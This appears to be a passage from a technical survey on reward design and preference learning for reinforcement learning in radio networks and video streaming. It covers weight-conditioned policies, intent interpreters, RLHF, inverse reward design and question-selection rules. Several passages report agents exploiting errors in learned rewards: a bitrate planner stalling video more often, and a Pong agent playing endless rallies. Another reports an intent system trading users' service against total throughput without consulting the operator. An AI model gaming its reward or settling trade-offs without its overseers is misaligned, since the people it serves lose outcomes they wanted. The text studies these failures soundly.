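Toure and colleagues addressed changing priorities by making the weights an input to the policy. Their simulated base station serves one of eight devices in each slot. Each slot produces three rewards, for throughput, for fairness between devices and for avoiding dropped packets. The operator sets a number w between 0 and 1. The policy's objective is to maximize the weighted total of the rewards, with weights of w on throughput, 1 − w on fairness and a fixed 0.5 on avoiding drops.

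In training, the program draws a new w at random for each episode. It stores the three rewards separately, so it can reuse one experience under several different weights. A slot that was good for throughput and bad for fairness is a success with w = 0.9 and a failure with w = 0.1, and the neural network learns from both. The operator can then change w at any time without retraining. With all the adjustable weight on fairness, the policy delivered 13.78 Mbit/s with a fairness score of 0.984 (1 means every device received the same amount) and dropped 17.9% of packets. It beat proportional fairness, a standard scheduling rule, on all three measures.

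For the two-phone cell, with the weight on throughput fixed at 1, an ideal policy of this kind would act as in run A when the weight on delay is below 2/3, as in run B when it is between 2/3 and 2, and as in run C when it is above 2. This makes it easy for the operator to change their mind, but they still have to supply the weight on delay.

### From a stated intent to a radio setting

Network operators don't normally think about their goals as weights in a reward function. Gajjar and Shah point out in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) that staff currently translate business goals and service agreements into numerical thresholds and reward functions by hand. *Intent-based networking* is meant to automate this step. An intent is a statement of what the network should achieve, but not how, such as "maximise coverage while minimising energy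 use".

Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, describe a system from Ericsson that does this with three components, which they tested in a detailed 5G simulator:

- **Interpreter.** A small language model turns the operator's sentence into a structured template of objectives and limits. After training on examples of the task, it filled in 98% of templates correctly, compared with 11.3% before. A second small model steps in when the network keeps missing a target.
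- **Optimiser.** About once a second, this program adjusts the preference weights by Bayesian optimisation, using reports of how the network is performing.
- **Controller.** A reinforcement learning policy that takes the weights as input makes the radio decisions, in less than a millisecond each. In the test it performed link adaptation, which means choosing how densely to pack data into the radio signal. Denser packing carries more data but causes more errors.

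The controller has two competing rewards, one for the bits each packet delivers and one for using little spectrum and time. Putting all the weight on delivered bits made the controller so aggressive that about 60% of transmissions failed. Throughput peaked with a weight of about 0.34 on delivered bits. The optimiser finds such weights by trial, so the operator never has to see them.

In one test, the intent was to maximise throughput in the cell and give one class of traffic 99.99% reliability. The optimiser moved the weight on delivered bits close to zero for the reliable traffic and to about 0.45 for ordinary broadband. The reliable traffic exceeded its target for 94% of the two-minute simulation.

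In another intent, the operator asked for maximum cell throughput and at least 7 Mbit/s for streaming users "whenever possible". Users with a poor signal could not reach 7 Mbit/s, and trying to get them there used resources that would have carried more data for others. The interpreter lowered the target in limited steps, and total throughput rose by 4.79%. The words "whenever possible" allowed some reduction, but they did not specify how far the target could fall or how much a user at the edge of the cell should lose for the sake of the total, and the system decided both without consulting the operator.

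CoSlice also uses a language model to set weights for faster agents. Each slice has its own agent, which requests a share of the spectrum and tries to limit both how far the slice falls short of its service targets and how much spectrum it uses. A preference vector gives the relative importance of these two aims, and the language model adjusts it based on a summary of recent traffic. In one example, all slices started with a weight of 0.5 on their service targets. The broadband and time-critical slices were often missing theirs, so the model raised their weights to 0.6. It lowered the machine-type slice's weight to 0.4 because that slice was doing well and could spare some spectrum.

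On an emulated 5G network, CoSlice reduced the average shortfall from service targets by 19.4% with three slices and 37.9% with six, compared with the best alternative. When Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time, the language model alone reduced the shortfall by 7.6% with three slices and 1.0% with six. Training the agents beforehand to respond to a range of preferences reduced it by a further 17.6% and 47.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came only once the agents could act on the weights they received.

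CoSlice uses a language model to infer priorities from traffic reports and written instructions. This may be a reasonable way to divide spectrum to meet agreed targets, but it gives no new information about what the operator or the users want.

### A reward learned from viewers

In *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained Jade, a system for choosing video bitrates, on an existing database of 43,200 human ratings. Each of 32 viewers had rated 1,350 streaming sessions from 0 to 100. The sessions differed in picture quality, interruptions and other respects.

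The usual approach is to average the ratings for each session and fit a formula to the averages. But the viewers used the scale differently. Some sessions received scores ranging from 0 to 100, and one viewer's lowest score was around 60. Averaging can therefore hide what most viewers prefer. Suppose two viewers give session X 70 and session Y 65, while a third gives X 10 and Y 90. Y has the higher average, 73 against 50, although two of the three viewers preferred X.

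Huang and colleagues therefore used only the order of the scores. They trained the model to rank pairs of sessions as viewers had, using about 5.8 million pairs, each scored by a single viewer. The loss function, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model, penalises the model for ranking a pair the wrong way round. The researchers then measured how often each model agreed with viewers on pairs held back for testing.

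| Way of scoring a session | Agreement with viewers' rankings |
|---|---|
| Seven existing QoE models | 60.2–67.0% |
| Linear formula fitted to the rankings | 67.3% |
| Average of the viewers' actual ratings | 72.2% |
| Neural network fitted to the rankings | 75.5% |

The existing models include hand-written formulas and some that other researchers fitted to ratings. Formulas that engineers have used to train and judge video players did only modestly better than guessing, which would get about half the pairs right. No model that gives each session one number can score perfectly, because viewers disagree with each other.

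The 75.5% may overstate how well the neural network would do on new videos. The training set has almost exactly four times as many pairs as the test set, which suggests that the researchers split the data randomly by pair rather than by session. If so, many of the test sessions also appeared in training pairs.

### When the better model gave worse video

The neural network's scores matched viewers' judgments more often, but some of its predictions were strange. With picture quality fixed at a very low level, its score could rise as the video stalled for longer. The linear formula never did this, because it subtracts a fixed amount for each second of stalling.

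Such errors matter once a program searches for the behaviour with the highest score. When Huang and colleagues gave the neural model to a planning algorithm that picks bitrates by looking several chunks ahead, the video stalled 11.47% of the time, almost twice as much as when the same algorithm used the linear formula. This is called over-optimising a learned reward. With a reinforcement learning agent trained only on the neural model, the video stalled 4.1% of the time. The agent's average score on the neural model itself was 21% lower than that of an agent trained on the linear formula. Exploiting the model's errors can't explain a low score on that same model, so the neural reward was also harder to learn from.

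Jade combines the two:

reward = ω × linear score + (1 − ω) × neural score

The mixing weight ω is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, divided by the largest possible entropy. With six bitrates to choose from, an untrained policy that picks each one equally often has ω = 1, so the reward comes entirely from the linear formula. If the policy later picks one bitrate 90% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time, ω is about 0.27 and the neural model supplies most of the reward.

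The reasoning is that an untrained policy produces many kinds of poor behaviour, for which the neural model is least reliable and the linear formula is good enough. Once the policy behaves sensibly, it mostly encounters sessions that the neural model can score well, and the finer distinctions become useful. Training also concentrates on network conditions where the policy is still uncertain, so that the linear formula keeps its influence there. The combined reward gave results about 25% better than either model alone.

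Huang and colleagues report that Jade improved QoE by between 8% and 38% over existing methods. These figures come from simulated playback with no viewers, scored by the same neural model that supplied much of Jade's training reward. On fast connections, Jade scored 36% higher than RobustMPC, an established planning method, although picture quality was only 0.2% better and stalling only 1.14% lower. Huang and colleagues conclude that these conventional measurements don't capture some things viewers notice, such as the timing of interruptions. Jade may also have learned to produce patterns that the neural model overrates. A test with new viewers could distinguish between these explanations.

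### Questions that a person has time to answer

Jade learned from ratings already in a database, and the Ericsson system interprets intents an operator has already stated. Neither has an agent that chooses questions to ask people.

Network studies with agents that learn their goals by asking people are rare, if they exist at all. A single search of the preprint server arXiv returned none, but that is too little to establish that none exist. The discussion of reward design in Lu and colleagues' survey covers weighted sums, constraints and the sensitivity of results to the reward, and mentions no agent that questions people. Cai, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks*, see hand-made rewards as a limitation of current methods, but the remedy they discuss is to have a language model design the reward.

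*Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (Tandon, Mishra and colleagues) describes a closely related method for tuning computer servers. Users state their requirements and rank the metrics by importance. A language model then writes ten candidate reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. A program discards the policies that break the requirements too often and ranks the rest by the users' priorities. The results guide another round of candidates. However, the users give all their information at the start, and the system never chooses a question to ask them to resolve its uncertainty.

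Asking people is hard in a radio network partly because they answer too slowly. If an operator took ten seconds to say which phone to serve, the scheduler would make at least 10,000 more decisions in the meantime, and the answer would come too late for the packets in question. Even the next layer of control, which adjusts settings such as each slice's share of the spectrum, works in cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second. Wang and colleagues kept their language model out of the fast loop because it took an average of 508 ms to respond, compared with 6.5 ms for their small slice agents, and a person would take even longer.

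A person would also struggle to judge a single decision, because its effect on delay depends on what happens in later slots. The viewers in Jade's database likewise rated whole sessions, not individual bitrate choices.

Useful questions are therefore about policies or trade-offs. For runs A and B, the question is "Would you give up 20 Mbit/s to reduce delay from 40 ms to 10 ms?" A policy that takes weights as input makes such questions easier to prepare, because it can produce both runs without retraining. The layered controllers also leave time for a reply. For example, Ericsson's interpreter works over seconds or minutes when it supervises radio functions. When streaming users can't reach 7 Mbit/s, it could show the operator how targets of 6 and 5 Mbit/s would affect everyone else in the cell, while the controller keeps using its current weights.

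## How does a person's answer become a reward?

When an operator prefers run B to run A, their answer only compares two runs, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a reward for every time slot. To work out that reward, the program uses a model of how people answer. For each goal the operator might have, the model gives the probability that they would answer "B". When the operator does answer "B", the program raises the probability of the goals that made that answer likely, and the agent then trains on a reward that reflects the updated probabilities.

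### Six kinds of question

Comparisons are the most common kind of question, but a program can also ask for a rating, a correction or a demonstration. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback share one structure, in which the person chooses from a set of options and a *grounding* links each option to some behaviour of the machine. The table describes six questions to the operator in these terms.

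| Question | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: "Which of these two runs is better?" | The two runs | The run itself |
| Rating: "Was this run good or bad?" | Good, bad | "Good" stands for the run shown, "bad" for the run that the operator expected |
| Correction: "Change what is wrong with this run" | Every change the operator could make | The run with that change carried through |
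| Demonstration: "Show how you would do it" | Every run the operator could produce | The run itself |
| Feature question: "Which feature mattered most in your choice?" | Throughput, delay | That feature's share of the difference between the runs |
| Choice of reward: "Which of these reward functions is best?" | The reward functions on offer | The behaviour that an agent learns from each |

Treating a rating as the reward can mislead an agent, because people tend to judge a machine against their expectations. An operator may mark a mediocre run as good because the previous one was worse. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret "bad" as a preference for the run that the person expected. They cover only good-or-bad ratings. A scale from 0 to 100 would need a further assumption about what each number means, and the viewers in Jade's database had no common standard.

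Corrections come from robotics, where a person pushes a robot's arm away from something. The push changes the arm's position at one moment, and the program smoothly bends the rest of the path to fit. It then treats the bent path as the person's choice from all the paths that other pushes would have produced. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, because the person preferred it standing still to whatever it was about to do.

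The feature question comes from *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* by Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), who ask it together with a comparison. The person chooses among features instead of runs, but the same formula for choices applies.

### A choice with errors

People sometimes pick the worse option, especially when the difference is small. Jeon and colleagues give the chance of choosing option c as

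P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / [sum of exp(β·R(c′)) over every option c′]

where R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher reward. With β = 0 every option is equally likely, and with a very large β the person almost always picks the best one. For a comparison of two runs, the formula reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952:

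P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_B − R_A)))

Only the difference in reward matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Jeon and colleagues also derive the general formula from the weaker assumption that the person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

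### One answer from the operator

In the scheduler example, the program scores throughput and low delay from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and the two weights add up to 1. These scores replace the units used in the earlier examples. Behaviour A mostly serves the near phone and scores (0.9, 0.3). Behaviour B divides the slots more evenly and scores (0.5, 0.8). The program initially assigns equal probability to three candidate weightings and assumes that β = 5.

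| Candidate weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of picking B | Probability before | Probability after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Under the first candidate, B's reward is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is 0.22 less than A's. The chance of picking B is therefore 1/(1 + exp(5 × 0.22)) = 0.25. When the operator does pick B, *Bayes' rule* gives the new probability of each candidate:

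P(w | B) = P(B | w) × P(w) / [sum of the same product over all candidates]

For the first candidate, the product is 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.083. The three products add up to 0.548, so its new probability is 0.083/0.548 = 0.15. The answer has more than halved the probability of this throughput-heavy weighting without ruling it out. The middle candidate's probability hardly changes, because that candidate made both answers about equally likely. If the agent's only aim is to maximise expected reward, it can train on the average of the candidates weighted by their new probabilities, which is (0.39, 0.61).

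If the program had assumed that the operator never errs, it would have eliminated the first candidate and given the other two a probability of 0.5 each. For each further answer, the program multiplies by that answer's likelihood in the same way. A second, independent answer of "B" to the same question would lower the first candidate's probability to 0.06 and raise the third's to 0.65. Each kind of question can have its own β.

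The meaning of an answer also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the operator had a third option, behaviour C, which scores (0.3, 0.9), and still picked B. The operator has then passed over the run with the lowest delay as well, and the probabilities become 0.22, 0.38 and 0.40. In a comparison, the program supplies the options, but interpreting a demonstration requires an assumption about which behaviours the person could have produced, and a wrong assumption distorts the result.

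### How much an answer tells

The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. A demonstration can carry much more, because the person has selected one run from a vast number of possible runs. In a small gridworld that Jeon and colleagues use as an illustration, a comparison of two paths to the same goal shows only that the person wants the robot to stay off a rug, while a demonstration also shows the goal.

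Bıyık and colleagues start with demonstrations, which give the program a rough idea of the weights, and then use comparisons to refine it. They prove that this order yields the most information. But even skilful demonstrations can mislead. Basu and colleagues had earlier found that people want a self-driving car to drive more defensively than they drive themselves.

A feature question adds information to a comparison when several features could explain the choice. In the two-feature scheduler it adds nothing, because B can only have won on delay. If B also used less energy, the operator could have chosen it for either reason, and asking which feature mattered most would help identify the reason. The chance that a person names a feature depends on its weight multiplied by the difference between the two runs on that feature, so a large difference in an unimportant feature has little effect.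 Basu and colleagues treat the comparison and the feature answer as independent pieces of evidence, which would count the same fact twice in the two-feature case.

Basu and colleagues tested the idea with ten people and a simulated car whose reward had seven features. Each person answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a feature question, and the program learned a reward from each set. The participants then watched the two resulting cars in ten new situations and chose the one trained with feature questions 74% of the time. In a small pilot, the researchers had also estimated β from people's answers. They got 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question, so people chose much more consistently when they were also asked about features. The feature question may not account for all of the improvement, because the program also selected pairs that differed in only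 a few features, which are easier to compare.

### Replacing the weights with a neural network

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to three candidates. But nobody has a short list of features for a video game, and a neural network has far too many possible settings to assign a probability to each. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept the Bradley–Terry model and let a neural network compute the reward. RLHF grew out of this method, which runs three processes at the same time:

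1. The policy, a second neural network, acts in the game or simulation, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward that the first network predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person as video clips. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
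3. The program trains the reward network to predict all the answers collected so far.

To predict an answer, the program adds up the network's rewards over each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula needs no separate β, because training can make the rewards themselves larger or smaller. Training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −ln p for each pair, where p is the probability the network gave to the person's answer. If the network gave B a probability of 0.83 and the person picked B, the loss is 0.19. If it gave B only 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and training changes the network more. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip.

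Christiano and colleagues trained an *emsemble* of three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rewards after putting them on a common scale. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is far better. The Bradley–Terry model on its own predicts almost no errors in such cases. With the 10% assumption, the predicted probability of an answer never exceeds 95%.

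With 700 comparisons from people, agents that never saw the true reward nearly matched agents trained on it in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results varied on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the real score because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

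The contractors took three to five seconds to answer each question. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, and the computing cost $25. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, in less than an hour with 900 comparisons.

In one test in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", all the questions came at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips showed only beginner play, so the reward network learned only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what was missing. The answers came from a simulated teacher that knew the true score, so human error played no role. This failure is a strong reason to keep asking questions as the policy changes.

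Another test replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, the agents learned much less well from these totals, probably because they varied so much in size that the network had difficulty predicting them. On Atari, neither comparisons nor totals were consistently better.

### What newer systems do differently

Some newer methods fit the answers without a separate reward network. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* takes the policy's own probabilities instead. The method in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that the policy gives to each action in a trajectory and calls the product π. The predicted chance that a person prefers B is then

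P(B preferred to A) = π(B)^α / (π(B)^α + π(A)^α)

where α plays the part of β. If the policy is twice as likely to take B's actions as A's and α = 1, this chance is 2/3. Training on the answers makes the policy itself more likely to behave like B.

A plain comparison records which clip the person preferred but not by how much, so *ResponseRank* (2025) also ranks the comparisons by how strong each preference was.

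In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a program that starts from demonstrations but relies on them more for some features than for others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep it carefully away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The program keeps what it learned about the laptop, starts afresh on the distance to people, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Its comparisons then focus on the neglected feature, and it gives the person a short explanation asking them to focus on that feature too. The choice formula has a separate β for each feature, set to zero for features outside the explanation. In simulation, the improved starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with people, both the starting point and the explanations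 helped.

### A written reward as an answer

An engineer who writes a reward function has also told the program something about the goal. In practice, engineers adjust a reward until the agent behaves well in the situations they test. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about which behaviour is good in those situations, and only there. If the written weights are w̃ and the true weights are w, the chance that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to

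exp(β · w·φ̃)

where φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that an agent learns from w̃ in the test environment. This is the choice formula again, with all the reward functions that the designer could have written as the options. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into probabilities for the true one. An exact calculation would require finding the behaviour that each alternative reward produces, so the researchers use approximations. One of them treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour in the test environment.

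Suppose an engineer gives energy a weight of zero when testing the scheduler in a laboratory where every policy uses the same amount of energy. An ordinary agent would conclude that energy doesn't matter. An agent using inverse reward design remains uncertain about the weight, because any other value would have led to the same behaviour in the laboratory.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer's reward sends a robot to a target and favours dirt paths over grass. The training maps contain only these kinds of terrain, but 5% of the new maps is lava, which the designer forgot. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design samples reward functions that fit the evidence and looks for a route that does well even under the worst of them. Some of those functions heavily penalise lava,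 so the robot goes around it.

The same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold if the training maps had none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will be better to ask the designer about such cases. Inverse reward design also can't correct a trade-off that was wrong in the test. The hurried engineer's weights of (1, 0.5) led to run A in the two-phone cell, and the method would count this as evidence that the engineer wanted run A. The method suits a case like P23's in Hungry Thirsty, where the reward worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart.

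A designer can reduce the uncertainty by writing several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a reward for each environment without considering the others, and the program combines these rewards as separate evidence about a single true reward. A network engineer could write one reward for an office building's network and another for a stadium's.

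### Asking the designer to choose

The designer's final reward shows which behaviour was best in testing, but not how the others rank. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) learn this ranking by asking the designer to choose from small sets of reward functions. In their example, Alice wants a program to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 nonstop flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never chose one. The program then offers her two reward functions that ignore stops. One would book a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the $7 flight to both, but by choosing the second reward function she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

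Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated designers. After as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, the learned rewards worked better in new environments than those from ordinary inverse reward design. Selecting the questions rather than choosing them at random improved the results further. In another version, the designer sets one or a few weights, for instance with sliders, while the program holds the rest fixed. The experiments did not test whether real designers would answer as accurately as the simulated ones.

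Suppose the scheduler has only two available behaviours, A and B. An agent trained on the reward function (0.8, 0.2) learns A, and one trained on (0.2, 0.8) learns B, so choosing between these reward functions has the same effect as comparing A and B. But (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) both lead to B, so asking the operator to choose between them based on the resulting behaviour would reveal nothing.

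### What the answers can't determine

Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* if enough data would single it out. Usually, several reward functions fit equally well, however much data there is. *UBP2* (2026), which describes a method for learning from comparisons, therefore presents its learned reward as one of a group that would produce the same answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between reward functions each kind of data cannot reveal.

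The operator's answers don't always determine the scale of the rewards. If the operator never errs, doubling all the rewards changes none of the answers. Errors help because their frequency depends on the size of the difference in reward. If the operator picks B 83% of the time and β is 5, the difference must be 0.32. But a β of 10 and a difference of 0.16 would also predict 83%, so the answers determine the scale only if β is known. Adding a constant to the reward in every slot also leaves the answers unchanged when the clips are equally long, so Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero.

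When people compare complete runs from the same starting state, their answers also can't reveal potential-based shaping, because it adds the same amount to each run. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no number of demonstrations can reveal it either. This ambiguity is harmless because shaping doesn't change the best policy. More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter which reward function the program learns, as long as every one that fits the data leads to behaviour that is best under the true reward function.

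That condition can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose error-free answers rank run A below run B and run B below run D. We can't tell from this ranking whether a policy that always produces B is better than one that produces A half the time and D the other half. The standard gamble was designed to answer this sort of question.

A reward learned from demonstrations can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose half of all densely packed transmissions get through. A reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for every attempt, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two. In a cell where 90% get through, the first reward averages 0.9 per attempt while the second is still 0.5, and an agent could learn different behaviour from each. Comparisons of short segments can distinguish these rewards because the person sees which transmissions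 failed.

Other ambiguities come from the person. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds to the choice model how much attention the person gives each pair and any habit of favouring one option regardless of reward. An operator who picks clip B, shown on the right, 83% of the time may strongly prefer it, or may have a habit of clicking on the right-hand clip. The paper proves that if these habits can vary freely from pair to pair, any reward function fits the data, so more answers of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

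*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that comparisons can identify the total reward but not the separate objectives within it. With three or more objectives, infinitely many ways of dividing the total are consistent with the answers. This is a further limit for networks, where Toure and colleagues kept throughput and fairness as separate rewards so that an operator could change their relative weight later.

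When comparisons don't fully determine the rewards, another kind of question sometimes can. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each option as having an average reward and a spread, to allow for varying opinions. Comparisons alone can't determine the averages or the spreads, since doubling all of them leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Judgements against two fixed standards can determine both, for example if an operator says whether a run is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

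### When it helps to choose the pairs

Some ambiguity comes only from the choice of pairs, so a program that chooses which pairs to ask about can remove it. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features, with positive weights that add up to 1, as in the scheduler example. It proves that a fixed dataset of any size can leave the weights undetermined, even if every answer is correct. In the paper's example, one option in every pair is better on every feature, so the answers are the same whatever the weights are.

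A reward model fitted to such data would predict further comparisons of the same kind perfectly, so its accuracy on held-out pairs would not show whether its weights were wrong. Any error would appear only when the agent had to give up some throughput for lower delay.

A program that chooses its pairs can instead find the weights by repeated halving. A has 0.4 more throughput than B, and B is 0.5 better on delay, so the two are equally good when the weight on throughput is 0.5/(0.4 + 0.5) = 0.56. If the operator never makes mistakes, the answer "B" means the weight is between 0 and 0.56. The program then looks for a pair that would be equally good at 0.28, and so on. Seven answers narrow the range to less than 0.01. With m features and a permitted error of ε, the number of questions grows roughly as m × log(√m/ε).

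This requires the program to produce pairs with particular trade-offs, which may be difficult in a real network. Wrong answers are a bigger problem. Ge and colleagues handle them by asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer, but an operator who remembers their last answer would probably repeat it.

If people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, fixed data can also recover the weights, provided that the pairs differ in enough ways. This works because the frequency of each answer depends on the difference in reward between the two options. Halving the error in the weights then takes about four times as many answers with either method, according to Ge and colleagues' bounds. Their clearest result in favour of choosing the pairs is therefore for people who answer without errors, or whose errors don't follow a known pattern.

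## Which question should the agent ask next?

A program that chooses its own questions needs a *selection rule*, a formula that scores each possible question. The program asks the question with the highest score and rescores the rest after each answer.

The scheduler example shows how the common rules differ. The program still has three candidate weightings for throughput and low delay: (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). It gives them equal probability and uses β = 5. The table gives scores for four questions. Behaviours A and B, from earlier, score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.8), and the other behaviours are made up.

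| Question | Chance of picking the second option under each weighting | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.25, 0.56, 0.83 | 0.057 | 0.495 | 0.18 bits |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1)? | 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.137 | 0.500 | 0.48 bits |
| (0.6, 0.6) or (0.5, 0.5)? | 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 | 0 | 0.470 | 0 |
| A or an identical copy of A? | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

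### Three ways to score a question

Christiano and colleagues used *ensemble disagreement* with their three reward networks. Each network predicts the answer, and the program asks about the pair for which the predictions vary most. In the table, each weighting stands in for one network, and the score is the variance of the three chances. The rule correctly gives a score of zero to the last two questions, whose answers would teach the program nothing.

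How useful disagreement is for choosing questions depends on the ensemble. Networks trained on the same few answers can share a mistake, so they agree and the program never asks about it. They can also disagree about bizarre behaviour just because none of them was trained on anything like it. A larger ensemble gives a better measure, but each extra member is another network to train.

*Volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced for learning rewards in 2017, starts from a geometric idea. If the operator never errs, each answer cuts away part of the space of possible weights, and a good question removes a lot whichever way the operator answers. With errors, the score becomes

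1 − [sum of (average chance of the answer)² over the possible answers]

For A against B, the average chance of "B" is 0.548, so the score is 1 − (0.548² + 0.452²) = 0.495. The highest possible score for two options is 0.5, which occurs when the program assigns both answers the same probability.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that this formula has a serious flaw. Two identical options always get the highest possible score, because the person is equally likely to choose either. In the table, comparing A with itself scores higher than comparing A with B. The formula had worked in practice only because the search for a good question usually stopped before it found the highest-scoring one, which is useless.

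*Information gain* avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the weights:

information gain = H(average chance) − [average of H(chance) over the weightings]

H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the answer in bits, which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. For A against B, the average chance of 0.548 has an entropy of 0.993. The entropies under the three weightings are 0.811, 0.989 and 0.653, which average 0.818, so the gain is about 0.18 bits. For (1, 0) against (0, 1), the entropy of the average chance is 1 and the average entropy is 0.517, so the gain is about 0.48 bits. For (0.6, 0.6) against (0.5, 0.5), all the weightings give the same chance of each answer, so both terms are 0.956 and the gain is zero. The gain equals the amount by which the answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about the weights.

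Under this rule, the program considers only the next question, although the best series of questions might start with one that seems mediocre. Planning the whole series would take too much computation. Bıyık and colleagues show that when the program chooses from a finite set of questions, a series chosen one at a time is at least 63% as informative as the best series of the same length.

### Information gain for a neural network

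The calculation above averaged over three weightings, but a reward network has far too many possible settings for that. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train the network briefly on a few answers, find 200 directions that capture how its numbers changed during that training, and track uncertainty only along those directions. After each new answer, a Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking a changing estimate) updates the probabilities. The program can then draw 100 plausible networks and use them in place of the three weightings.

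Zhou and Biyik compared this method with four others, including ensembles of five networks, on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 answers each. It predicted held-out answers at least as well as the other methods and ran about five times faster than the ensembles. Of the rules they compared for choosing questions, information gain was the only one that did at least as well as random questions with all five methods. Disagreement and a rule based on the entropy of the answer alone each did worse than random questions with at least one method.

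### Easy questions and near-ties

Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty, so it favours questions that the program can't predict but the person can answer confidently. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that might move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can judge. Comparing two very different speeds is easier for the person and teaches the robot more.

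They tested the two rules with 15 people in simulations of driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions. This is good evidence against volume removal, but the study didn't test randomly selected questions with the participants. With simulated people, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection.

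Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, seem to recommend the opposite. They argue that pairs with almost equal rewards are the informative ones. Their aim is to predict the preferred option correctly for every pair in a dataset. Suppose the program estimates one difference in reward as 0.8, give or take 0.5, and another as 0.1, give or take 0.3. The first estimate is less precise, but the program already knows which option wins. It does not know the winner of the second pair, so it should ask about that one. In general, their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

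margin of error − |estimated difference|

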